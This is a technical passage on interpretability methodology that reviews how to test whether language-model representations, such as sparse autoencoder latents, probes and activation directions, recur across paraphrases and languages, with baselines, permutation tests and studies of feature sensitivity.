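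Testing whether an RSA score is better than chance needs some care. Twenty concepts give 190 pairs, but each concept is part of 19 of them. If "small" has an unusual activation in both languages, 19 entries of each table shift together. A standard significance test would treat the 190 pairs as independent observations and so overstate the evidence. A permutation test avoids this by shuffling the concept labels in one table, moving whole rows and columns together, and recalculating the correlation each time. This keeps the dependence between the entries and breaks only the match between the languages. With $K$ shuffles, the p-value is

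$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s^{(k)} \geq s\}}{K+1},$$

where $s$ is the real score and $s^{(k)}$ is the score after shuffle $k$. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex*, a study of sighted and blind people, used 10,000 shuffles for this reason. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* uses the same kind of test on brain scans from only four people, too few to treat the differences between people as a random sample.

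CKA can be well above 0 even for unrelated activations, and Gröger and colleagues show that the expected score increases with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. For independent, normally distributed vectors with $d$ dimensions and $n$ inputs, it is roughly $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.93 for 4,096 dimensions and 300 sentences. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the effect is usually smaller, but a raw CKA of 0.8 on a few hundred sentences may be little evidence of similarity. A neighborhood measure is less affected. It finds the $k$ inputs closest to each input in English and calculates what share of them are also among the $k$ closest in French. The share expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, or about 1% for ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs.

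### How much overlap to expect from unrelated inputs

Jaccard overlap seems to avoid this problem because two random sets from a large dictionary share almost no latents. Suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents and each input activates 50. Two random sets share $50 \times 50 / 16{,}384 \approx 0.15$ latents on average, so their Jaccard overlap is about 0.0015, and almost any observed overlap looks large by comparison.

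Real sets are not random, however. Some latents are active on nearly every input, perhaps because they respond to ordinary English prose or to a position late in the sentence. Say that 20 of the 50 are of this kind. Any two inputs now share those 20, and the union contains the 20 plus 30 others from each input:

| Pair of inputs | Shared latents | Latents in the union | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
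| Two random sets | 0.15 on average | about 100 | 0.0015 |
| Unrelated inputs with 20 latents in common | 20 | 80 | 0.25 |
| Paraphrases | 35 | 65 | 0.54 |
| The same paraphrases without the 20 | 15 | 45 | 0.33 |

The paraphrases score 0.54, which is over 350 times the score for random sets but only about twice the score for unrelated inputs. Removing the 20 common latents lowers the paraphrase score to 0.33 and the unrelated score to nearly 0. A score of 0.54 alone could be strong evidence of shared content, or it could be what any two English sentences would score if the same 35 latents were active on every sentence. An unrelated-pair baseline, which is the same measurement on inputs that share form but not meaning, distinguishes the two cases.

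In Karne's data, the gap between random sets and unrelated sentences is just as large. A text activates about 22 of 16,384 latents, so random sets would have an overlap of about 0.0007. Karne paired each English sentence with an unrelated Russian one of similar length and found an average overlap of 0.13, or about five shared latents. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases averaged 0.39, or about 13 shared latents. The difference of 0.26 is the evidence for shared content. The overlap at the best layer was 0.57, which should be compared with the highest baseline at any layer. For paraphrases within English, Karne compared the overlap with the maximum possible value of 1, because two texts can't have the same wording and different meanings. Unrelated English sentences would still have been useful, since they would show how much of the overlap comes from latents that are active on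 most English text.

Gröger and colleagues propose a way to build the baseline into the score. They shuffle the matching between inputs many times and take a high score from the shuffled results as the threshold $\tau$, typically one that only 5% of them exceed. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\, 0\right),$$

which is 0 for anything at or below the threshold and 1 for a perfect match. Latents that are active everywhere stay active after shuffling, so they raise $\tau$ along with $s$. The shuffle only controls for what all the inputs share, though, so ruling out topic still takes harder controls, like the tennis sentence with the players swapped.

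Low overlap also needs a baseline. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared the latents of a new type of SAE with those of a standard one by measuring the overlap between the inputs on which each latent is active. With one setting, 68% of the new latents had no counterpart, defined as a best overlap below 0.1. Two standard SAEs trained from different random starting values also gave 68%, so the figure does not show that the new design caused the difference. Rare latents raised the number, because two latents that are each active on only a few inputs will usually have a low overlap by chance.

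### What happens to a signature when the meaning changes

A baseline can show that overlap is higher than chance, but not that a set of latents changes in the way a concept should. Bolik and colleagues tested directly for such changes. They define a signature as the set of latents active on a token, or the union of those sets for several tokens.

The researchers first trained ReLU SAEs to reconstruct artificial activations, each a sum of known directions. They then compared the set of latents active for two directions together with the union of the sets active for each direction alone. The two would be identical if each direction activated the same latents alone and in combination. In the smaller experiments, with 50 dimensions and 10 to 100 directions, the Jaccard overlap was typically between 0.8 and 1. The errors in narrow SAEs were mostly missing latents, with few unexpected ones. In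 larger experiments, with 1,000 dimensions and up to 5,000 directions, the match was poor when the SAE had far fewer latents than there were directions, and it improved sharply as the SAE got wider. These experiments assume that activations are sums of directions, so they show that an SAE can preserve this structure, but not that a language model has it.

A TopK SAE cannot pass this test because it always activates a fixed number of latents, so its failure is not evidence about the model's concepts. If $k$ is 50 and two directions activate completely different latents, the union of the two sets has 100 latents but the combined direction can activate only 50, so the Jaccard overlap is at most 0.5.

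Bolik and colleagues next looked at natural text, searching 30,000 short snippets from The Pile, a large public collection of text, for ones with similar signatures. Because the union over a whole snippet would have been too large to be useful, they matched each token with the token in the other snippet that shared the most latents, and averaged the number of shared latents. The resulting groups often made sense to a human reader. One contained news about political conferences, with the highest overlap often on the host city. Another contained encyclopedia entries listing the possible meanings of a name. There the overlap was highest on the names, although they were all different, and not on the shared phrase "may refer to". This suggests that the signatures capture more than repeated words. However, the entries have the same format, so a group like this could reflect a type of document as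 easily as a concept. The evidence also consists of examples, without a measure of how coherent the groups are.

People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, and psychologists have collected such ratings for many categories. To compare signatures with these ratings, Bolik and colleagues inserted each word into the sentence "This is a …" and measured the Jaccard overlap between the signature for the category, such as "bird", and the signature for each member. For most categories, the ranking by overlap had almost no correlation with the human ranking. Cosine similarity between the model's ordinary word vectors did no better, so the SAE is probably not the only reason for the mismatch. The overlaps did correlate with cosine similarity between the model's activations, so the signatures reflect some structure in the model.

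The sets did somewhat better at separating categories from each other, for example birds from tools. The researchers grouped the words by similarity and scored the groups against the human categories, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. At the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, cosine similarity scored 0.43 and the SAE sets scored about 0.30, with both SAEs tested doing worse than cosine. For Gemma 3 27B, cosine scored 0.40 and the six SAEs scored between 0.27 and 0.44, so testing only one SAE could have led a researcher to conclude that sets are slightly better than vectors or that they are much worse.

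The last experiment is the most relevant to recurrence. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents for "shovel" should remain active when someone adds "yellow". Bolik and colleagues built 200 sequences in which they added up to five adjectives to a noun, and always compared the latents at the noun. If $F_0$ is the noun's signature without adjectives and $F_k$ its signature with $k$ of them, the rate of loss is

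$$R^{(k)} = \frac{|F_0 \setminus F_k|}{|F_0|}.$$

Adding adjectives typically deactivated between 20% and 60% of a noun's latents. This share rose with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth, and in the deeper layers a single adjective deactivated about half. The first adjective usually caused the largest loss.

In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, mostly on the noun itself. Of those, around 80% had a value near zero at the noun before the SAE applied its threshold, and only a few were strongly negative. This looks more like a weak signal than active suppression, although Mistral 7B showed the opposite pattern. Another possible cause is interference from the directions for other concepts. Adding random latent directions to an activation caused losses of a similar size in some layers, but did not reproduce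 the increase with depth. A specific latent for "yellow shovel" could also have replaced the general one, but SAEs designed to reduce that problem lost latents at similar rates, so it is unlikely to be the main cause.

The loss rates would be easier to interpret with a baseline, such as the loss from replacing "shovel" with "senator". If that replacement removed 95% of the latents, a 50% loss from adding an adjective would leave much of the noun-specific signature intact, but if it removed only 60%, hardly any would be left. Adding a word that barely changes the meaning would also help, because an adjective both modifies the noun and moves it to a later position. Bolik and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to paraphrases, which should preserve meaning, whereas an adjective changes it. The result is still good evidence against treating a set of latents as a list of the concepts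 in a text, with each latent staying active as long as its concept is present.

### When a signature counts as stable

A stable signature must recur on inputs with the same content. For a single latent, feature sensitivity measures this as the probability that a latent active on one text is also active on another text with the same meaning. But a latent that is active on everything has perfect sensitivity, so the signature must also be absent from controls. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) combines the two requirements by taking how often a latent stays active on a paraphrase of the same text and subtracting how often it is active on a paraphrase of a different text. A latent that is active on 90% of true paraphrases and 85% of mismatched ones has a gap of only five percentage points, so it should not count as a signature of any particular content.

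The result should also hold under reasonable changes to the activation threshold. If "small" and "petit" share latents only when every value above zero counts as active, the overlap may consist of weak activations that have little to do with smallness. Raising the threshold will shrink both sets and usually change the overlap, so the relevant measure is the difference between the overlap and the baseline at each threshold. The result should also hold under reasonable changes to the cutoff for excluding overly common latents.

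It is harder for a signature to survive a change of instrument, and what should survive depends on the claim. Karne repeated the measurements with SAEs that had 262,144 latents instead of 16,384, with SAEs that allowed more active latents, and with a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. The overlaps were lower throughout with the larger dictionary and with Llama, but changing a sentence's script still affected the set of active latents less than changing its language, and sentences with the same meaning still overlapped more than the baseline. These results show stability for whole sets, but many individual latents have no counterpart in another SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that about 35% of an SAE's latents were still unique to it after comparison with several retrained copies. The claim that latent 317 is the model's concept of smallness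 therefore needs a stronger result than the claim that sentences about small things have similar signatures. A probe for smallness that separates the same inputs would help support either claim, because it does not use the SAE's dictionary.

These checks lose much of their value if the researcher tries every combination of token, layer, threshold and measure and reports the best one, because this inflates the score. The safest approach is to choose the settings on one group of concepts and measure recurrence on another.

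## Recurrence across paraphrases

The simplest test of recurrence is to reword a sentence and see whether the same internal state returns. The strength of this evidence depends on how much the wording changes. "Describe the hunting habits of domestic cats" is a paraphrase of "Describe the hunting behavior of domestic cats", but six of its seven words are the same. A state that responds only to the word "hunting" would return as reliably as a state for the concept. "Detail how house cats pursue and capture prey" is a much better test because it shares only the word "cats" with the original.

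*Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) includes both paraphrases in a dataset that also has near-copies with a different meaning, such as "Describe the sleeping behavior of domestic cats". The sentence about sleeping is much closer to the original in wording than the one about capturing prey, but further from it in meaning. The model's state for the original should therefore be closer to its state for the sleeping sentence if states reflect wording, and closer to its state for the prey sentence if they reflect meaning.

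Each of the dataset's 1,400 groups has an original sentence, 20 paraphrases, ten sentences that change a detail and ten on another topic. For the original "What is the official language of France?", one sentence that changes a detail is "What is the national currency of France?", and one on another topic asks about the longest river in South America. If the river question were the only control, an internal state that represents France could be mistaken for one that represents official languages.

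Another language model usually writes the paraphrases, so someone has to check that they keep the meaning but change the wording. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* used GPT-4o to rewrite each of 150 texts twice with different words and sentence structure, and kept 295 of the 300 paraphrases after review. Some words, especially names, still carry over. The paraphrase of a sentence about the band BIGBANG keeps the band's name and the words "musical" and "language", so an internal state for the band could recur just because the name is repeated.

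Small changes in meaning are also easy to miss. "I saw the man with a telescope" seems to paraphrase "I saw the man who was holding a telescope", but it could also mean that the speaker was looking through the telescope. Dasgupta and colleagues put such pairs in a separate category for ambiguous cases. If a state doesn't recur across one of these pairs, the reason may be that the two sentences differ in meaning.

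### Feature sensitivity

For a single SAE latent, researchers measure recurrence across paraphrases as feature sensitivity. Let $A_i(x) = 1$ if latent $i$ is active on text $x$, and let $\text{Para}(x)$ be the distribution of paraphrases of $x$. The definition in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* is

$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x : A_i(x)=1}\; \mathbb{P}_{x' \sim \text{Para}(x)}\left[A_i(x') = 1\right].$$

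A latent's sensitivity is the share of a text's paraphrases on which the latent stays active, averaged over the texts that activate it. If a latent labeled "smallness" is active on ten texts and stays active on an average of 60% of each text's paraphrases, its sensitivity is 0.6.

The usual way of labeling latents misses this because it relies on texts where the latent is active, which don't include the cases where it fails to respond. A latent that is active on 50 harmful requests may look like a general detector even if it is inactive on most other harmful requests.

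Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimated how common this problem is. They used newly written texts in place of paraphrases of particular sentences, in four steps:

1. Search two million tokens of ordinary text for 15 short passages on which the latent is active. Ten are the passages with the strongest activation, and the other five are a sample weighted by strength.
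2. Show these passages to GPT-4.1-mini with the active tokens marked, and ask for ten new passages that share whatever the examples have in common.
3. Run the new passages through the model and the SAE.
4. Calculate the share of new passages on which the latent is active.

The prompt to GPT-4.1-mini did not include a written description of the latent. Automatic descriptions were sometimes too general, and including them made the new passages less likely to activate the latent. Leaving them out also means a low score cannot result from a bad description.

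The researchers excluded latents with fewer than 15 examples. They then shortened the examples to about 20 tokens. Many of the other latents were inactive on their own shortened examples, so the researchers kept only those that stayed active on at least 90% of them. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, the two rules removed 51% of latents at a width of about 65,000 and 79% at about a million. The remaining latents are relatively common and need little context, so they are probably the easier cases.

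The main analysis used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 sampled latents, 2,061 passed the filters, and most of those had high sensitivity. 1,347 of the 2,061 scored at least 0.9 on an automated interpretability test, which checks whether a language model can use a description of a latent to predict where it will be active. Among these, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. So about 6% of the latents that look most interpretable miss at least half of the texts they should respond to. That is a fairly small share, but reading a latent's best examples doesn't show whether it is one of them.

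To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written bad passages, human judges compared 102 passages with real examples for the same latent, without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the real examples. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated. The low scores therefore mostly reflect the latents rather than the quality of the passages. However, three of the eight highly interpretable latents with a sensitivity of zero may have failed because the new passages began with the key words and gave the model no earlier context.

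High scores are less informative than low scores, which came from latents that failed on texts very similar to their own examples. The researchers illustrate the method with a latent for watermelon, and their new passages about a sorbet recipe and an eating contest both contain the word "watermelon". A latent that tracked only that token would get a perfect score on them.

Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider. In Gemma Scope it averaged 0.92 to 0.94 at a width of about 65,000 and 0.85 to 0.87 at about a million. Smaller SAEs of seven designs showed the same trend, and adjusting for how often latents were active did not remove it. One possible cause is feature absorption, in which, for example, a general math latent stays inactive on a text about algebra because a more specific algebra latent is active instead. A wider SAE has room for more of these specific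 latents.

### Why latents drop out of the active set

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* looks for the cause in TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ latents with the highest scores. The main experiments use layer 8 of GPT-2 small and measure sensitivity on real paraphrases. They average each text's activations over its tokens before applying the SAE, although the SAE was trained to reconstruct single-token activations.

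People who widen an SAE usually also let more latents be active. When the researchers went from 3,072 latents with $k = 32$ to 12,288 with $k = 128$, the average sensitivity of rare latents, which are active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, fell from 0.650 to 0.585. For common latents, which are active at least half the time, it fell from 0.998 to 0.956. Latents of medium frequency lost about as much as rare ones, going from 0.683 to 0.617, although the paper describes the loss as selective. The averages leave out about three-quarters of the larger SAE's working latents, which are active less than 0.5% of the time, because there is too little data on each.

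To separate the effect of width from that of $k$, the researchers trained SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare latents at each value.

| Setting | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Sensitivity fell by almost 15 percentage points as $k$ increased but hardly changed with width. Reconstruction improved over the same range of $k$, so someone who chose an SAE for how accurately it reconstructs would tend to pick one with less stable rare latents.

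The explanation is that a larger $k$ moves the cutoff to a part of the ranking where the scores are close together. If $a_{(j)}$ is the $j$th highest score, the gap at the cutoff is

$$m = a_{(k)} - a_{(k+1)}.$$

The share of texts with a gap below 0.01 rose from 10% at $k = 32$ to 54% at $k = 128$. A latent's distance above the cutoff also predicted whether it stayed active when the text was paraphrased. Among the eighth of active latents closest to the cutoff, 94% became inactive, compared with 0.6% of the eighth furthest from it. The same relationship held at six other layers of GPT-2.

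Suppose $k = 3$ and four latents have scores of 5.00, 3.10, 2.02 and 2.00. A paraphrase changes the last two scores to 2.00 and 2.01, so the fourth latent replaces the third in the active set. The Jaccard overlap between the two active sets is 0.5, but the cosine similarity between the two lists of scores is above 0.9999. Someone looking only at the active sets would conclude that a concept had disappeared, even though the scores had barely changed.

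The real changes were larger than in this example but still modest. In the group closest to the cutoff, the average latent fell from 120th to 156th out of 12,288, which matters only because the SAE discards everything after 128th. Bolik and colleagues saw something similar in one model when they added adjectives to nouns. So when a latent drops out, its score before the cutoff is applied can show whether the model's state changed a lot or the latent narrowly missed the cutoff.

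The researchers also tried to fix the problem during training. For each latent $i$ that is active on a text $x$, they add a penalty unless its score on the paraphrase $x'$ is comfortably above those of its closest competitors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_i\left[\gamma - \left(a_i(x') - B(x')\right)\right]_+.$$

Here $B(x')$ is a smoothed average of the scores just below the cutoff, $\gamma$ is the desired margin, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. On 1,712 pairs not used to choose the settings, the penalty raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.83 percentage points, from 0.467 to 0.555, and barely worsened reconstruction. In the earlier comparison, a more generic contrastive objective, which pulls the activations of matched texts together, had lowered this sensitivity by 8 points. The ranking penalty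 worked less well in other models, raising sensitivity by 1.7 points in Qwen2.5 1.5B and lowering it by 0.8 in Gemma 2 9B.

In another of the paper's measurements, which covers the whole active set, the share of latents that stayed active on a true paraphrase rose from 0.690 to 0.755. Its lead over the share for mismatched paraphrases grew only from 0.238 to 0.248, so the mismatched share also rose, from about 0.45 to 0.51. Most of the improvement therefore came from latents that were active on more texts in general, and only about one percentage point of it was specific to the right meaning.

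The effect of $k$ also differs between the two studies. Tian and colleagues found that at a given width, SAEs with more active latents had higher sensitivity, the opposite of the GPT-2 result. The type of SAE probably doesn't explain this, since they saw the same general trend across several designs, including TopK. The difference might come from the texts, because a new passage that contains the key word is an easier test than a paraphrase, or from averaging over tokens. Width may also have its own effect. In the Gemma 2 9B experiments for *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, making the SAE four times wider while keeping $k$ at 64 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.672 to 0.647, although the cutoff was no more crowded. These results don't yet support either width or $k$ as a general explanation.

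### Latents that are supposed to track wording

Low sensitivity is not always a defect. A language model must predict exact words, so it needs information about grammar, tone and spelling as well as meaning. A latent for formal language should become inactive when someone rewrites a contract in casual English. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* acknowledges that some rare latents may encode details that a paraphrase changes, and leaves open whether the latents that become inactive correspond to concepts people would recognize.

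This objection applies less to the low scores that Tian and colleagues found, because they asked GPT-4.1-mini to preserve every consistent trait of the examples, including grammar and formatting. A latent for formal language should therefore have been tested on formal passages. The objection is much stronger against studies that use true paraphrases, where a sensitivity of 0.585 could be an average over unstable latents for meaning and good latents for wording.

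One way to distinguish them is to test each latent on both a paraphrase and a sentence with the same form but a different meaning. For the sentence about cats hunting, the paraphrase could be the one about capturing prey, and the sentence with the same form could be the one about cats sleeping.

| Active on the paraphrase? | Active on the same form with another meaning? | What the latent may track |
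|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The meaning |
| No | Yes | The wording or grammar |
| Yes | Yes | Something both share, such as the topic |
| No | No | A specific combination of wording and meaning, or nothing stable |

Only the last row likely indicates instability, and the latent's score before the cutoff would help to check this. A single pair of sentences isn't enough to decide, because a latent for cats would be active on all three sentences here. The pattern over many pairs would show which latents a paraphrase should turn off.

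### Wording and meaning in the whole activation

SAE cutoffs are not an issue for researchers who work with the activation vector itself. The vector nearly always changes somewhat when the wording does, so they ask which directions change. Dasgupta and colleagues subtract the activation for the original sentence from the activation for each variant, reading both at the last token. From these differences they compute one covariance matrix for the paraphrases, $S_{\text{para}}$, and another for the sentences with a different meaning, $S_{\text{diff}}$. They then look for directions $v$ with a high value of

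$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^\top S_{\text{diff}}\, v}{v^\top S_{\text{para}}\, v}.$$

A change of meaning moves the activation a lot along such a direction, while a paraphrase moves it very little. The researchers call the part of the activation defined by the best directions, typically 32, the invariant part, and the rest is the remainder.

Directions can easily look stable on the sentences used to find them, because ten paraphrases can differ from the original along at most ten of several thousand dimensions and don't vary along the rest. The researchers therefore used half of each group's variants to find the directions and ran their tests on the other half.

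The main test is a form of activation patching. The researchers replaced the invariant part of the original sentence's activation with the invariant part from another sentence, then measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes. Across nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, the divergence was between 0.03 and 0.05 when the replacement came from a paraphrase, between 0.34 and 0.43 when it came from a sentence in the same group with a different meaning, and about 0.98 when it came from another group.

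Some of this difference follows from how the researchers chose the directions. Paraphrases vary little along them, so inserting a paraphrase's invariant part barely changes the activation. The larger effects of the other sentences are better evidence because they show that later layers respond to changes in these directions. However, a big enough change in almost any direction would affect the output.

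Wording and meaning did not separate completely, either. When the researchers replaced the remainder instead, the output changed by similar amounts whether the replacement came from a paraphrase or from a sentence with a different meaning. They conclude that the remainder probably still contains some meaning. They also had to find new directions for every group, so the directions that distinguish hunting cats from sleeping cats may not work for questions about France. These results are evidence that meaning is stable around one sentence, but they fall well short of showing that each concept has a reusable direction.

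In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) measured how much of the similarity between sentences in DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) comes from grammar. They collected about 2,000 sentence pairs with the same parts of speech in the same order but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also used paraphrases with different structures, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care".

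The similarity score is 1 if the sentences in one set have the same nearest neighbors as their partners in the other set, and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated. Random pairs scored 0 at every layer. Pairs with the same grammar scored above 0.7 at every layer when the researchers joined the activations of the last six tokens into one long vector. Grammar alone can therefore produce a high score, and it would raise the score of a paraphrase that keeps the structure of the original. True paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the middle ones. Averaging over tokens, which discards most information about word order, raised the score for paraphrases and lowered it for pairs with the same grammar.

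Like CKA and RSA, this score can be high even when no particular state recurs. The researchers' next experiment comes closer to showing recurrence. They translated each sentence into six languages, averaged the activations of the translations to get a vector $T$, and removed the part of the English activation $X$ that lies along it:

$$X - \frac{X \cdot T}{\lVert T \rVert^2}\,T.$$

Removing the translation average $T$ from both a sentence and its English paraphrase greatly reduced their similarity, mostly in the middle layers. Removing the average for an unrelated sentence reduced it less. Since $T$ includes neither English sentence, their similarity must depend partly on something they share with the translations, which is unlikely to be English wording.

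Removing $T$ had little effect on the similarity between sentences with the same grammar, so the model seems to store grammar at least partly apart from meaning. When Acevedo and colleagues instead removed an average over sentences with the same grammar, measures of meaning worsened more than grammatical similarity had without $T$.

### Paraphrase controls for probes

Paraphrases can also show whether a linear probe has learned the style of its training data. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. Because the incorrect answers might also have differed in style, the researchers tested Qwen2 7B with five versions of every answer. In the few dimensions most relevant to correctness, the model's activations varied 17.4 times as much between correct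 and incorrect answers as between versions of the same answer.

The five versions behind that ratio were barely paraphrases. One was the original answer, and the other four added an opening such as "To be precise," or "Simply put," without changing the answer itself. The researchers also read the activation at the last token, right after the model had processed identical text in every version. The control shows that a few extra words at the start don't matter much, but the probe could still depend on the answers' style or vocabulary, which the control didn't vary.

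The researchers also trained a probe on the original answers and tested it on the new versions for questions it had not seen. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, was 0.926. In their main experiment, a probe for the same model scored 0.94 on unseen questions, which suggests that the added openings lowered the AUC very little. The researchers compare 0.926 with the probe's score of 0.998 on its training answers, but this is a less useful comparison because the probe had already seen those answers, which inflated its score.

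A larger change of form had a much greater effect. Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and applied them to HaluEval, which presents questions, passages and answers together in a different format. The probes did worse than chance, with AUCs between 0.18 and 0.47. New probes trained on HaluEval scored about 0.98 or higher, so the information was present. However, the directions for correctness in the two datasets were almost at right angles. The datasets also differ in subject matter and kinds of error, so format may not be the only reason for the failure.

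In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) reworded the question they asked a model about a sentence but kept the sentence the same. Their probe uses the model's activation for a sentence such as "Yesterday, we watched a movie" to predict how the model would answer a question about it, for instance whether it is in the past, present or future tense. For truthfulness, the model was asked to answer "Yes" or "No" in one version of the question and "True" or "False" in another. Rewording had varied effects on how well a probe could predict the model's answers.

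The probe's input is the activation for the sentence alone, before the model has seen any question, so it is the same for both wordings. The wording can change the model's answer and how closely a linear function of that activation matches it. Valer and colleagues train the probe on the model's own answers, right or wrong, so a difference in results should not be read as a failure of recurrence, since it could arise from an identical internal state if the model handles one wording better than the other.

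## Recurrence across languages, code and mathematical notation

Even the most thorough rewording of the sentence about hunting cats kept the word "cats", whereas a Chinese translation would share almost no tokens with the original. Translation between distant languages also changes the word order and much of the grammar.

To see how much each change of form matters, Karne used Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Switching alphabets replaces nearly every token but keeps the language, the wording and the meaning. The table gives the Jaccard overlap between the sets of active latents, averaged over all layers of Gemma 3 27B.

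| What differs | Pair of sentences | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| All three | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All three, and the meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian one | 0.13 |

Shared tokens can't easily explain the overlap between the two alphabets, since the sentences have hardly any in common. Changing the language lowered the overlap more than rewording did, although Serbian and Russian are closely related. This larger drop could have happened without any loss of meaning, because the model has to predict more Russian after reading Russian, and the last token's activation has to include information about the language.

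Individual latents are less reliable than these averages suggest. Karne selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose automatic labels described content. These latents were inactive on the Serbian translations up to four times as often as on English paraphrases. The selection explains some of this gap, because it favored latents that work in English. It can't explain why the latents were also inactive on the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as on the same text in Latin script.

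Translation preserves much of a text's layout, as well as its names, numerals and topic. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that many of the latents most widely shared among six languages respond to punctuation before an answer or to the start of a reasoning step.

Grammatical concepts can also recur across languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes for properties such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages, using a middle layer of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. For each probe, they identified the 32 SAE latents that most influenced its output. Probes for the same property in different languages shared up to half of these latents, compared with an average of 13.9% for probes of different properties.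 One latent was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

Removing every latent that mattered in at least two languages lowered the probes' performance in Llama 3 to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them lowered it to 64%, so a small number of latents accounted for most of the drop. These results show which latents the probes relied on, and the model may not use the same ones. But Brinkmann and colleagues also changed grammatical properties of the model's translations by adjusting such latents.

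A sentence and its translation may overlap because both are plural and in the past tense, not because they share a concept such as smallness or bridges. Karne matched the unrelated sentences for length but not for grammar, so shared grammar could explain some of the difference between 0.39 and 0.13.

### The antonym circuit in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered when asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. For each prompt, they built an attribution graph, a diagram of how latents influenced one another and the answer. The three graphs had the same main parts. Latents for smallness, active at the adjective, and latents for antonyms, active at the final token, together activated latents for largeness. Other latents, some of which respond to an opening quotation mark in a particular language, set the language of the answer.

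The groups that the researchers considered multilingual contained 27 latents, 20 of which were active on all three prompts. Only 10 appeared in all three graphs after the researchers pruned the graphs to the most influential latents. Most of the 27 latents therefore recurred, but their influence varied between languages.

The researchers next changed one part of the computation at a time:

- **Operation:** They suppressed the antonym latents and activated synonym latents found on an English prompt. The model answered with a synonym of "small" in the language of the question.
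- **Operand:** At "small", "petit" and "小", they replaced latents for size with latents for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- **Language:** They replaced the early latents that indicate the language with those for another language. The answer changed language but kept its meaning.

The operation and operand swaps are better evidence for a shared concept than the overlap of 20 latents, because replacing states from French and Chinese prompts with their counterparts from an English prompt did not change the language of the answer.

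To swap the operation, however, the researchers had to activate the synonym latents at six times the strength they reach on the English synonym prompt, though the answer began to change at about four times. That threshold was similar in all three languages, which fits a shared mechanism. But activations this strong are outside the model's normal range, so the experiment is clearer evidence of what the synonym latents can do than of what they do at ordinary strength.

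The antonym prompts are also a favorable case, because Lindsey and colleagues chose to present successes. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. One important step, from the antonym latents to those for largeness, seems to work by changing where the model attends, which the graphs cannot trace.

To check whether shared latents are common outside such examples, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. For each layer, they collected the latents active anywhere in a paragraph and computed their Jaccard overlap with those active in its translation. As a baseline, they used unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages. Overlap between translations was highest in the middle layers, while latents near the input and output were mostly specific to one language.

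Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap between languages than a smaller model did. The difference was largest for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that do not share an alphabet, so shared word fragments are unlikely to explain it. The comparison covers only two models, so it can't establish that size caused the difference.

### Why longer passages overlap more

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, revisited this measurement and found that the overlap between translations increased with the length of the text. They considered two explanations. Longer texts might accumulate more activations unrelated to meaning, such as weak accidental ones or those of latents that track position in the text. Alternatively, the model might need some context to build a full representation, which then becomes more similar across languages.

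They compared the first sentences of English and French versions of the same paragraph, and then the last sentences. First and last sentences are about equally long, so accidental activations should produce similar overlaps in both. The last sentences usually overlapped more, as the context explanation predicts.

As a control, Jermyn and Gurnee paired first sentences from unrelated paragraphs, and did the same for last sentences. The last sentences overlapped less than the first. Latents for position would have increased the overlap between any two last sentences, so they can't explain the result. Jermyn and Gurnee conclude that the model has a richer understanding later in the context, though they present this as an informal finding.

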